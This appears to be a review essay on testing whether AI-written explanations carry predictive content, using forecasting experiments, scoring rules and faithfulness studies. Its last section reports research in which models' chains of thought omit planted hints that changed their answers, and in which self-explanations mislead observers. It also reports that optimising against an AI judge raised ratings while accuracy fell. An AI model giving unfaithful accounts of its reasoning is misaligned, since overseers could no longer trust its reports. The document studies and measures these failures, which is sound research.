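The reversal test evaluates the system that writes the explanations, so it reveals little about any particular text. A system that can explain anything may still produce an explanation with content. For example, both answers about starved bacteria make predictions. If starved cells survive because they have stopped growing, feeding them during treatment should restart their growth, and the treatment should then kill more of them. If they die because they lack energy for repairs, feeding them should save some. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations, even if the same model wrote both with equal confidence.

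One system's explanations can also differ in quality. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared findings in radiation biology from an AI research agent called Kosmos with results for random sets of genes. One finding was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. These checks reused the data Kosmos had analysed and could confirm associations but not causes. Still, a single verdict on Kosmos would have been wrong about at least one finding.

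If an explanation is specific enough, a tester can check it without asking what else the language model would have written. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026), a language model examines cases that a simple statistical model predicted badly, suggests what the statistical model is missing, and writes the suggestion as a formula. In a task on making proteins in a test tube, the language model suggested that two ingredients work better together and added a term that multiplied their amounts. With the refined corrections, the predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in yield, up from 41%. In control tests with no real pattern to find, the method did not improve prediction. A language model may produce a plausible explanation for noise, but a formula based on that explanation should not predict new cases. Rezaei and Krishnan describe even the successful formulas as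 hypotheses, because a formula can predict well without describing the true mechanism.

Rejecting a reversed result can also be reasonable. In one of Zhang and Li's flipped files, a gene called RHO was most active in the eye's cone cells, although biologists know that it is a rod gene. Sonnet answered "rods" from known biology, on the grounds that the column "looks mis-annotated". Suppose that one file in 100 has a column mislabelled this way, and that the chance of biologists being wrong about RHO is one in 10,000. If either error would produce the pattern in the file, mislabelling is 100 times more likely. Sonnet's answer was therefore reasonable as a claim about eyes, even though it did not follow the supplied data.

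This defence does not cover most of the failures that Zhang and Li found. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed only 67% of flips that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in cell proportions, compared with 61% of all flips. If well-founded doubt were the main reason for ignoring flipped data, the gap should have been larger. To keep prior knowledge out of the test, a tester can choose an unfamiliar result or hide names, as Zhang and Li did for the genes.

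A model can pass the reversal test and still give an empty explanation. If asked why nails rust more slowly by the sea, it may correctly object that they rust faster. But if asked why they rust faster, the same model may answer that coastal environments are highly corrosive to iron, which only relabels the effect.

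## Testing whether the explanation improves forecasts of new experiments

The most direct test of an explanation's predictive content is to give it to someone predicting the results of new experiments and see whether the predictions improve. This takes more work than the earlier tests because someone has to run the experiments, but the tester no longer has to judge whether a text sounds explanatory.

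### The procedure

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the same forecaster predicts each experiment's result three times, reading a different text each time. A tester can adapt it as follows.

1. Save the explanation and do not edit it afterwards.
2. Choose several experiments whose results neither the explainer nor the forecaster has seen. Each should change one condition, and the plain description should leave the result open.
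3. Ask the forecaster for predictions from the description baseline, without any explanation.
4. In a fresh session, ask again with the explanation added.
5. In another fresh session, ask with a donor explanation in its place.
6. Run the experiments and give each forecast a loss, a number that grows as the forecast gets further from what happened.

If L_D, L_X and L_S are the average losses with the description alone, the explanation and the donor, then

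gain over the description = L_D − L_X, and gain over the donor = L_S − L_X.

Positive values favour the explanation. If the explanation beats the description but not the donor, the forecaster may have benefited from something any explanation would supply, such as a prompt to think harder. The same result can occur when the donor case is too similar, so the donor should match the explanation in length and style but come from a case with a different cause. Human forecasters can't forget what they have read, so each text should go to a separate group.

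### Scoring the forecasts

The loss should encourage forecasters to report what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest loss by stating their real probability. The Brier score, a common choice, is the average of (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q can expect a loss of

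p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected loss is lowest when q = p.

The absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome o is not a proper score for probabilities. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. With this score, an explanation that only made forecasters overconfident could appear to help them.

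The logarithmic score used for the rusting nails is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite loss, while a single Brier loss cannot exceed 1.

Judging a forecast by the reasoning behind it would take less work than testing it, but a score based on that reasoning had a correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 55,463 forecasts of world events, each with a written rationale. A language model scored each rationale on 60 features, such as whether the writer had looked at how often similar events happened in the past, and these were combined into one score. Accuracy was the difference between a forecaster's Brier score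 and that of the median recent forecast on the same question, which allows for some questions being harder.

Human ratings predicted accuracy less well than the language model's features. On the subset of forecasts that people had rated, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and the features at 0.23. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. The features were more useful for judging forecasters than for judging single forecasts, and correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season.

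### The bacteria, scored

Suppose the microbiologist whose flask contained a few surviving bacteria plans four experiments. She recruits students who know basic biology but have never heard of persistence, splits them into four groups, and gives each group a different text. The first group reads only the description. The second also reads "They show drellance", which uses the invented label. The third reads the mechanism, which is that a few of the cells have stopped growing and the drug kills only growing cells. The fourth reads a donor explanation from a different flask, where a few cells carried a gene for an enzyme that destroys the drug.

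All the forecasts in the table are invented, and the outcomes simplify the published results.

| Statement | Outcome | Description | Label | Mechanism | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival levels off if the drug stays in longer | True | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The drug kills the survivors' descendants as it killed the original culture | True | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Starving the culture first raises survival | True | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
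| Doubling the dose removes the survivors | False | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | | 0.2775 | 0.2775 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

For the description, the calculation is (0.5² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/4 = 0.2775. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, because these students suspected that the survivors were resistant. For the mechanism, the calculation is (0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²)/4 = 0.025.

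The mechanism therefore gains 0.2525 over the description, while the label gains nothing. Under the logarithmic score, the mechanism's average gain is about 0.58.

The mechanism's gain over the donor is larger, at 0.425, partly because the donor misled the students. If the donor had been about salt and rusting nails, they would presumably have ignored it, and the gain over the donor would also have been 0.2525. A large gain over a misleading donor is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a tester should always report it alongside the gain over the description.

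Four experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion. If doubling the dose had removed the survivors, the mechanism's score would have been 0.175 and its gain would have shrunk by more than half.

As with the rusting nails, the result depends on what the forecaster already knows. The microbiologist, or a language model that has read the published experiments, might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 from the description alone and gain nothing from the mechanism. Testing this explanation on such a forecaster would require an unpublished strain or drug for which the outcome is in real doubt. Even then, a good score would not prove that the explanation is true. This one scores well, although films of the bacteria show that it is partly false.

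### The Predictive Credit study

Ning and colleagues applied their design to explanations that a language model had written for planned changes to machine-learning programs. Of the 336 cases they studied, 120 were small learning problems they constructed. Another 72 came from Tox21, a public collection of tests of how chemicals affect particular biological targets, and 144 came from OpenML, a public library of prediction tasks.

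In one Tox21 case, a program learns to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will activate a certain receptor. The planned change makes the program use larger fragments of each molecule. The forecaster predicts how much this will change the program's performance on new molecules and gives a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and, in separate calls, made two forecasts with each text. The researchers recorded all the forecasts before seeing the results.

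To get testable claims, they used a prediction card with six fields. A card for the bacteria might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | Starving the culture first raises survival |
| Size of the effect | At least tenfold |
| Something to observe along the way | Cells stop dividing before the drug arrives |
| Conditions where the effect should appear | Drugs that kill only growing cells |
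| A result that would refute the claim | Starved cells stop dividing but die as fast as before |
| What would happen if a condition changed | Feeding the cells during treatment lowers survival |

The model seldom covered all six fields unprompted. In the constructed problems, none of its 60 ordinary proposals did, compared with 59 of 60 when it had to fill in a card. But its claims about direction were no more accurate with the card (57.6%) than without it (59.6%). Of the 111 claims about direction, 109 predicted an improvement, so always predicting improvement would have been about as accurate.

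The next table gives the average error of the forecasts, which is the average distance between the predicted and actual change. Errors can be compared only within a row. The last two rows come from later runs that used a different version of the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Setting and outcome | Description | Matched explanation | Donor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed problems, accuracy (percentage points) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
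| Constructed problems, log loss | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Tox21, ranking of molecules (ROC AUC) | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML, skill score | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| Tox21 with Flash | 0.0182 | 0.0202 | 0.0201 |
| OpenML with Flash and the full text | 0.0826 | 0.0831 | 0.0820 |

No row shows a confirmed gain over the description. The most favourable result is log loss in the constructed problems, where the matched explanation beat the donor by 0.051 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.108). Its gain over the description was 0.036 (−0.006 to 0.081). The donors here came from different planned changes, so they may have misled the forecaster, as the donor misled the students.

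Under decision rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the study's result was inconclusive for the constructed problems and negative for the other two settings. The Tox21 rule was a test of whether the cards made forecasts worse, so its negative result means only that the study did not confirm harm either.

The ranges give a less favourable picture. Ning and colleagues scored a range from L to U, when the actual result was y, as

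(U − L) + 10 × (the distance from y to the range, if y falls outside it).

This score is also proper, and it penalises both wide ranges and misses. In the constructed problems, explanations widened the average range for accuracy from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but the share of ranges that contained the result rose only from 59% to 61%. The score worsened from 19.3 to 23.1, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. On OpenML, the cards widened the ranges by 21%, but the share containing the result stayed near half, far below the intended 80%.

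### Agreement without accuracy

In Tox21, the cards made the forecaster more consistent but not noticeably more accurate. Ning and colleagues measured drift, the difference between two forecasts made from the same text. Matched cards reduced average drift by 64.5% and donor cards by 59.1%. When Flash repeated the task with the same cards, drift fell by about 60% with both kinds of card, while average error rose from 0.018 to 0.020.

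A card can reduce drift by giving both forecasts the same starting number, even if that number is wrong. In a follow-up that separated the cards' numbers from their prose, the numbers alone reduced drift. Replacing the prose with a donor's while keeping the numbers made no detectable difference to the error. The full card reduced drift four times as much in one Flash run as in another. On OpenML, average drift was slightly higher with the cards than without them.

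To check that the forecaster could use an explanation, the researchers wrote their own for 40 further problems. The planned change was to let a program use the squares and products of its measurements. This raised accuracy by 11.4 points where the underlying pattern was curved and lowered it by 1.1 points where it was straight. The true explanation revealed whether a problem's pattern was curved or straight, which the description did not.

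| Text | Average error (percentage points) | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 6.39 | 0.77 |
| True mechanism | 3.80 | 1.28 |
| False mechanism | 8.15 | 0.67 |

The true mechanism cut the error by about 40%, so the forecaster could use real information. It also increased drift, so a tester who took consistent answers as a sign of understanding would have preferred the false note.

### Why the explanations did not help

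The comparison with donors was weak in Tox21 and OpenML because the donor cases were almost the same as the originals. Ning and colleagues swapped explanations between two versions of one task that had the same planned change and amount of training data. The versions differed only in their random seed, which controls chance choices such as how the data are divided. In three quarters of these pairs, the change had an effect in the same direction in both versions.

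In one check, giving the forecaster the actual result of the other OpenML version in a pair halved its average error, from 0.092 to 0.046. The paired cases therefore had much in common, and a good explanation of the donor case might have been nearly as useful as one of the case itself.

This does not account for the lack of a gain over the description, which involves no donor. On OpenML, blank cards may be part of the reason. The model wrote its explanations there as free text, and a separate step that copied the claims onto cards left 78 of the 144 blank. But accuracy still did not improve in the later Flash run, which supplied the full text of every explanation. In the original run, forecasts made with the 66 cards that had some content had larger errors than those made with the description alone (0.086 against 0.069), though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results.

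More generally, the explanations may have given the forecaster nothing new, because the same model wrote the explanations and made the forecasts, using much the same facts. Such an explanation can help only if it includes reasoning that the forecaster would otherwise have skipped. The true notes about curved and straight patterns, by contrast, supplied a fact missing from the description. They show that the forecaster could use new information, but not whether the model's own explanations contained any.

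There may also have been little that anyone could predict. On OpenML, the forecaster's average error from the description was 0.0837 when the researchers combined its two forecasts, compared with 0.0834 for always predicting no change. One dataset, on Brazilian house prices, accounted for more than a third of the total error.

Averages can hide the fact that some explanations improve forecasts and others worsen them. In the Tox21 case about larger molecular fragments, the matched card predicted a fall of 0.010 because different fragments would become confused with each other. The donor card, for the same change to the same task, predicted a rise of 0.012 because larger fragments would capture more of the molecule's structure. The actual result was a fall of 0.020. The forecaster predicted a fall of 0.003 from the description alone, a fall of 0.013 with the matched card and a rise of 0.001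 with the donor card. The matched card improved the forecast, but the model had explained opposite results for nearly identical cases. In an OpenML case, the card made the forecast worse. It predicted a rise of 0.005 to 0.020 and moved the forecast from a rise of 0.0065 to a rise of 0.012, but the actual result was a fall of 0.0008.

The null result is more conclusive in some settings than in others. The intervals are consistent with an average reduction in error of at most about 3% on OpenML and 15% in Tox21, but as much as 36% for log loss in the constructed problems. So on OpenML, at least, cards like these did little to help this forecaster. An accurate explanation would also fail to improve forecasts if the forecaster already knew it, so the study does not show that the explanations were relabellings.

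### Forecasters who have not seen the data

A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a forecaster that has less information than the explainer. In *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent ran ten experiments in a simulated world and then wrote an explanation of limited length. A second model, the novice, made predictions from the explanation without seeing the experiments. The simulations covered ten subjects, including animal growth, the spread of a disease and moral judgements.

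Novices predicted less accurately than the agents that had run the experiments, so the explanations did not convey everything the agents had learned. They were useful for predicting animal growth but much less so for moral judgements. Each result comes from only five runs, and *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that this way of scoring explanations gave very high variance, so small differences between agents on this test are unreliable.

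Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, used a larger set of 300 tasks. They turned mechanisms from published papers into equations and used the equations to generate results for conditions found in real datasets. They also replaced the original scientific terms so that models could not recognise the source. An agent studied some of the results and proposed a mechanism. A separate forecaster, which saw only the agent's text, then predicted whether a change in one condition would raise the outcome, lower it or leave it the same.

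| Text given to the forecaster | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks | Log loss, easy | Log loss, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5's hypothesis | 43.7% | 28.8% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis | 64.6% | 49.3% | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
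| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 0.17 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's hypotheses beat both controls, so AI-written explanations can give a forecaster predictive information it lacks. On hard tasks, hypotheses from several weaker agents led to fewer correct answers than the mismatched text did. However, the mismatched text had by far the worst log loss because it made the forecaster confident in wrong answers.

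Giving each of the three answers an equal chance would produce a log loss of about 1.10. The forecaster did much worse than this with no text, so beating the empty control is easy. On hard tasks, its log loss was also above 1.10 with GPT-5.6 Sol's hypotheses, even though it chose the right answer about half the time. Part of the excess loss comes from unfinished tasks, which Xie and colleagues scored as if the agent had submitted an empty text.

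Xie and colleagues' result does not contradict the null result on OpenML, because the two studies used different baselines. Ning and colleagues' forecaster had the facts of the case with or without the explanation, while Xie and colleagues' forecaster had only the agent's text. A plain summary of the observations might have helped it too, but Xie and colleagues did not include one among their controls. To measure what an explanation adds to the data, a tester should give the forecaster a summary of the data in every condition.

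### Patterns in fake reviews

An explanation can also be tested on new data when nobody can run an experiment. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) begins with a simple statistical program trained on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake. Oddly, the program treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The researchers gave four language models the 30 most reliable clue words and asked what patterns lay behind them. One suggestion was that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names.

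Knowing that "Chicago" marks fake reviews of Chicago hotels doesn't help identify fake reviews of a Houston hotel, but this suggestion implies that "Houston" should mark them. When Qu and colleagues trained a program on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles, city names were among the strongest signs of a fake.

Adding all nine suggested patterns to the instructions at once improved each language model's accuracy on the Chicago reviews by between two and five percentage points. But the clue words came from those same reviews, so this was not a test on held-out data.

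The 480 reviews from the other three cities provided a fairer test. A program trained on individual words in the Chicago reviews classified 74.0% of the 480 correctly, and one trained on the patterns classified 71.7% correctly. Using both raised the figure to 77.9%, which is only 19 more reviews than with words alone. The program trained on patterns alone caught more of the fakes than the one trained on words (86% against 60%), but it also labelled more genuine reviews as fake.

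The study did not use donor patterns, but one of its comparisons serves a similar purpose. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to suggest patterns from its general knowledge, without any clue words. Its accuracy on the Chicago reviews was 66.9% with no patterns in its instructions, 69.6% with the patterns based on clue words, and 59.9% with the patterns from general knowledge. A plausible list of patterns was therefore not enough to improve the predictions.

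Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, got a larger gain on fake reviews with a system in which one AI agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them statistically. On reviews from a different source, GPT-4o was right 85.2% of the time with the system's hypotheses, 69.4% without them, and 75.8% when it saw a few labelled examples instead.

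Their work also shows why the choice of new data matters. An earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" identified Republican speakers in the US Congress. The phrase is typical of whichever party holds the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Held-out speeches from the same sessions would have supported the hypothesis, but the relationship reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

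New data are therefore a better test if they differ from the old in a way that could expose a false explanation, and a randomised experiment is better still. Sengupta and colleagues ran one on a company's website, after their system predicted that centred sign-up forms with a soft shadow would get 3.8 times as many sign-ups. Half the visitors saw the new design, which brought in 15,100 sign-ups, about 4.4 times the old design's 3,400. The experiment supports the prediction about the design as a whole, but it can't show whether the position or the shadow made the difference.

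### Allowing for easy predictions

Without a baseline, a high success rate may only mean that the predictions were easy. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 2,856 theories about AI research, then checked the theories' predictions against papers published in the following six months. The model generated some theories from memory alone and others using recent papers as well. The researchers asked it for either accurate or novel theories.

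| Aim and source | Predictions supported, when tested | Laws with any relevant evidence | Model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accurate, with papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novel, with papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

The theories that aimed for accuracy did well, but the model had rated most of their predictions as likely to succeed, so many were probably safe. Reading papers made little difference to these theories but nearly doubled the success rate of the novel ones. The model's confidence in the novel theories was much too high. Few papers tested their predictions, and Jansen and colleagues warn that researchers often leave negative results unpublished, which makes contrary evidence harder to find.

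Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, adjust for easy predictions directly. Their hypotheses concern the design and settings of machine-learning programs, for which complete tables of results already exist, so they could check every claim. Before scoring, a panel of other language models estimated how likely each possible claim was, without seeing the results. The researchers adjusted these estimates to fit how often such claims were true, and then calculated

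R = Σ(T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. If a system makes ten claims that the panel rates at 80% each and eight are true, R is zero. If the panel had rated them at 50%, R would be 3.

Claude Sonnet scored 1.77 higher on R when it drafted 30 claims and selected ten than when it wrote ten directly. The share of true claims also rose, from 79% to 83%. However, the gain was not statistically significant when Yang and Shi used Sonnet's own estimates as the baseline. As with the explanations on OpenML, it is harder to show that a model's text adds anything to the same model's own estimates.

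They also tried optimising their system to score higher with an AI judge that rated claims for novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models that generated claims, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

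## Testing a model's explanations of itself

Using an explanation to forecast the results of experiments on nails or bacteria can show whether it has predictive content, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Before answering, many models write a chain of thought, which is text that works towards the answer. This text can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the answer explains anything. In the table, a user has asked why nails rust faster by the sea.

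| | Answer with predictive content | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful chain of thought | The text recalls that salt water speeds up rusting, and this leads to the answer "salt". | The text recalls that textbooks call sea air corrosive, and this leads to the answer "coastal environments are highly corrosive to iron". |
| Unfaithful chain of thought | The text describes weighing salt against humidity, but the model answers "salt" only because the user mentioned that a neighbour blames it. | The text describes weighing salt against humidity, but the model answers "sea air is corrosive" only because the user's question contained the word "corrosive". |

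A chain of thought can report the model's reasoning accurately and still end by naming a phenomenon without explaining it. Training a model to report its reasoning more faithfully would not stop it from presenting names as explanations.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be empty too. Suppose a user asks why the model answered "salt" and it replies that salt seemed the most likely cause. This reply gives no way to predict which changes to the question would have changed the answer. Most recent tests of self-explanations measure whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do.

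### Hints and edited reasoning

The early tests planted a known cause of the model's answer and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited the chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the final answer stays the same despite such edits, the chain of thought probably contributed little to it.

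In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave an observer a model's explanation and asked the observer to predict the model's answers to related questions. They called this test counterfactual simulatability. One of their examples shows that the related questions are hard to choose. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The observer must then predict whether the model would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfect explanation of the first answer does not reveal what weight the model would assign to the bill.

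Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* again tested models with planted hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. One might expect higher rates from these models because they had learned to write long chains of thought before answering.

Tests of this kind work only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that newer models do so less often, leaving few cases to examine. They cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

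### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues use ordinary cases instead of traps. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. An observer, which is also a language model, sees the description, the answer and the description of a second, similar patient. It predicts what the first model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the observer's accuracy without and with the explanation, the normalized simulatability gain is

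NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed a net 30% of the observer's mistakes. If accuracy rises by the same nine points from 0.90 to 0.99, the gain is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

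Leakage-adjusted simulatability needs to correct for explanations that give away the answer. In this test, the observer already knows the answer about the first patient and has to predict the answer about another patient, so an explanation that only repeats the first answer adds no information.

The second case has to be close enough for the explanation to apply. Earlier researchers had inserted random words into a question or asked a language model to rewrite it, which could produce patients with medically impossible combinations of features. Mayne and colleagues took both cases from real datasets and required them to differ in at most two recorded features. Their 7,000 pairs came from seven datasets on subjects including diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should spare. They tested 18 models and used five language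 models as observers, four of them from the 18. The table gives results for six of the 18, averaged over the observers. The last column shows the cases where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
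| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped observers on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Larger Qwen 3 models had higher gains, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanation for the user helped observers more than the raw chain of thought. The chain of thought was about five times as long, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find.

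The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma 3 models scored below zero. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

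GPT-5.2's principle makes a clear prediction about the swapped case, so the explanation is not empty, but the prediction is false. Explanations in the other datasets did not seem to hide the use of race, sex or age in the same way. When predicting income, models gave highly misleading explanations about as often whether or not the two people differed in one of these characteristics, but more often when they differed in education or occupation.

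Explanations don't cause all of the observers' wrong predictions. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which makes perfect prediction impossible. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall has another cause. The count of highly misleading explanations also includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway.

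### Where the gain comes from

Without an explanation, the observers too often predicted that a small change in the case would change the model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. Stronger observers made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 12 points for the weakest observer and by 5 for the strongest. An explanation might reduce this error simply by making the first answer seem less likely to change, without conveying much about the model's reasons. A vacuous rationale, such as "I predicted heart disease because the profile as a whole pointed to it", would be a useful control for this.

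Mayne and colleagues used another control, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. This is stricter than using a donor explanation, because the replacement fits the case. The model's own explanations were slightly better in every family. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and in the Gemma 3 family it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Depending on the family, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

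One example shows what the rest of the gain may consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had joined the company recently, while Sonnet's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. For a second employee, who was better educated and had been there longer, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

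Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models can access information about themselves that outsiders cannot, but it also fits a weaker reading. A model that strongly associates short service with leaving will tend to mention short service when asked for reasons and to rely on it in the next case. It could do both without any record of how it reached the first answer.

### Experiments with edited prompts

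Predicting how a model will classify patients is relatively simple, because the description lists a few features and the answer is yes or no. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in much messier text, mostly real conversations with chatbots. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for behaviour that seems unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt to test possible causes and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

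In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by a number called "max", rounds down, and adds another called "min". If max is 10 and min is 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as though "max" were an upper limit.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
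| Rename the numbers "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Add a comment saying what the numbers do | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |

The investigator concluded that names that suggest limits cause the error. This explanation is informative because it predicts that neutral names should prevent the mistake and that removing the surrounding script should not. Saying only that "Gemma misread the code" would be compatible with every row of the table.

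Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results of the edits, not on the investigator's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between.

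This gap makes chance less likely to produce a wrong label. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so a measured change of 25 or 35 points could easily fall on the wrong side of a single cut-off at 30. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing, such as the idea that the surrounding script caused Gemma's error.

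Further checks removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not recur. For Gemma, these checks and a cap that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining claims concern behaviour with a fairly clear cause, so they may be easier to predict than most model behaviour.

### How well explainers predict the edits

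For Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones after reading only the conversation and the claim. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations could improve on this kind of baseline. They had two Qwen models explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, but the explanations gave no improvement.

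Next, they trained the Qwen models on the investigators' reports. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The models made confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and these were often wrong. The stronger observers already predicted well from the conversation, so relying on these claims was more likely to make their predictions worse.

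Training the models to answer yes or no to individual claims about themselves worked better. On claims from investigations they had not seen, they performed about as well as Opus 4.8. But their performance does not seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This test differs from comparing written explanations, so the finding does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, but it does make it less certain that models have privileged access to themselves.

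Karvonen and colleagues also planted hints to check whether a model attributes an answer to a hint only when the hint affected the answer. Some hints were claims that, for example, a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer to an exam question. Others gave the user's opinion on whether somebody had behaved badly. The table shows how often the explanations attributed the answer to the hint. Opus 4.8 served as an outside reader, explaining the larger Qwen model's answers.

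| Explainer | Exam hint changed the answer | Exam hint made little difference | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59% | 58% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 70% | 29% | 61% | 31% |
| Opus 4.8 | 91% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

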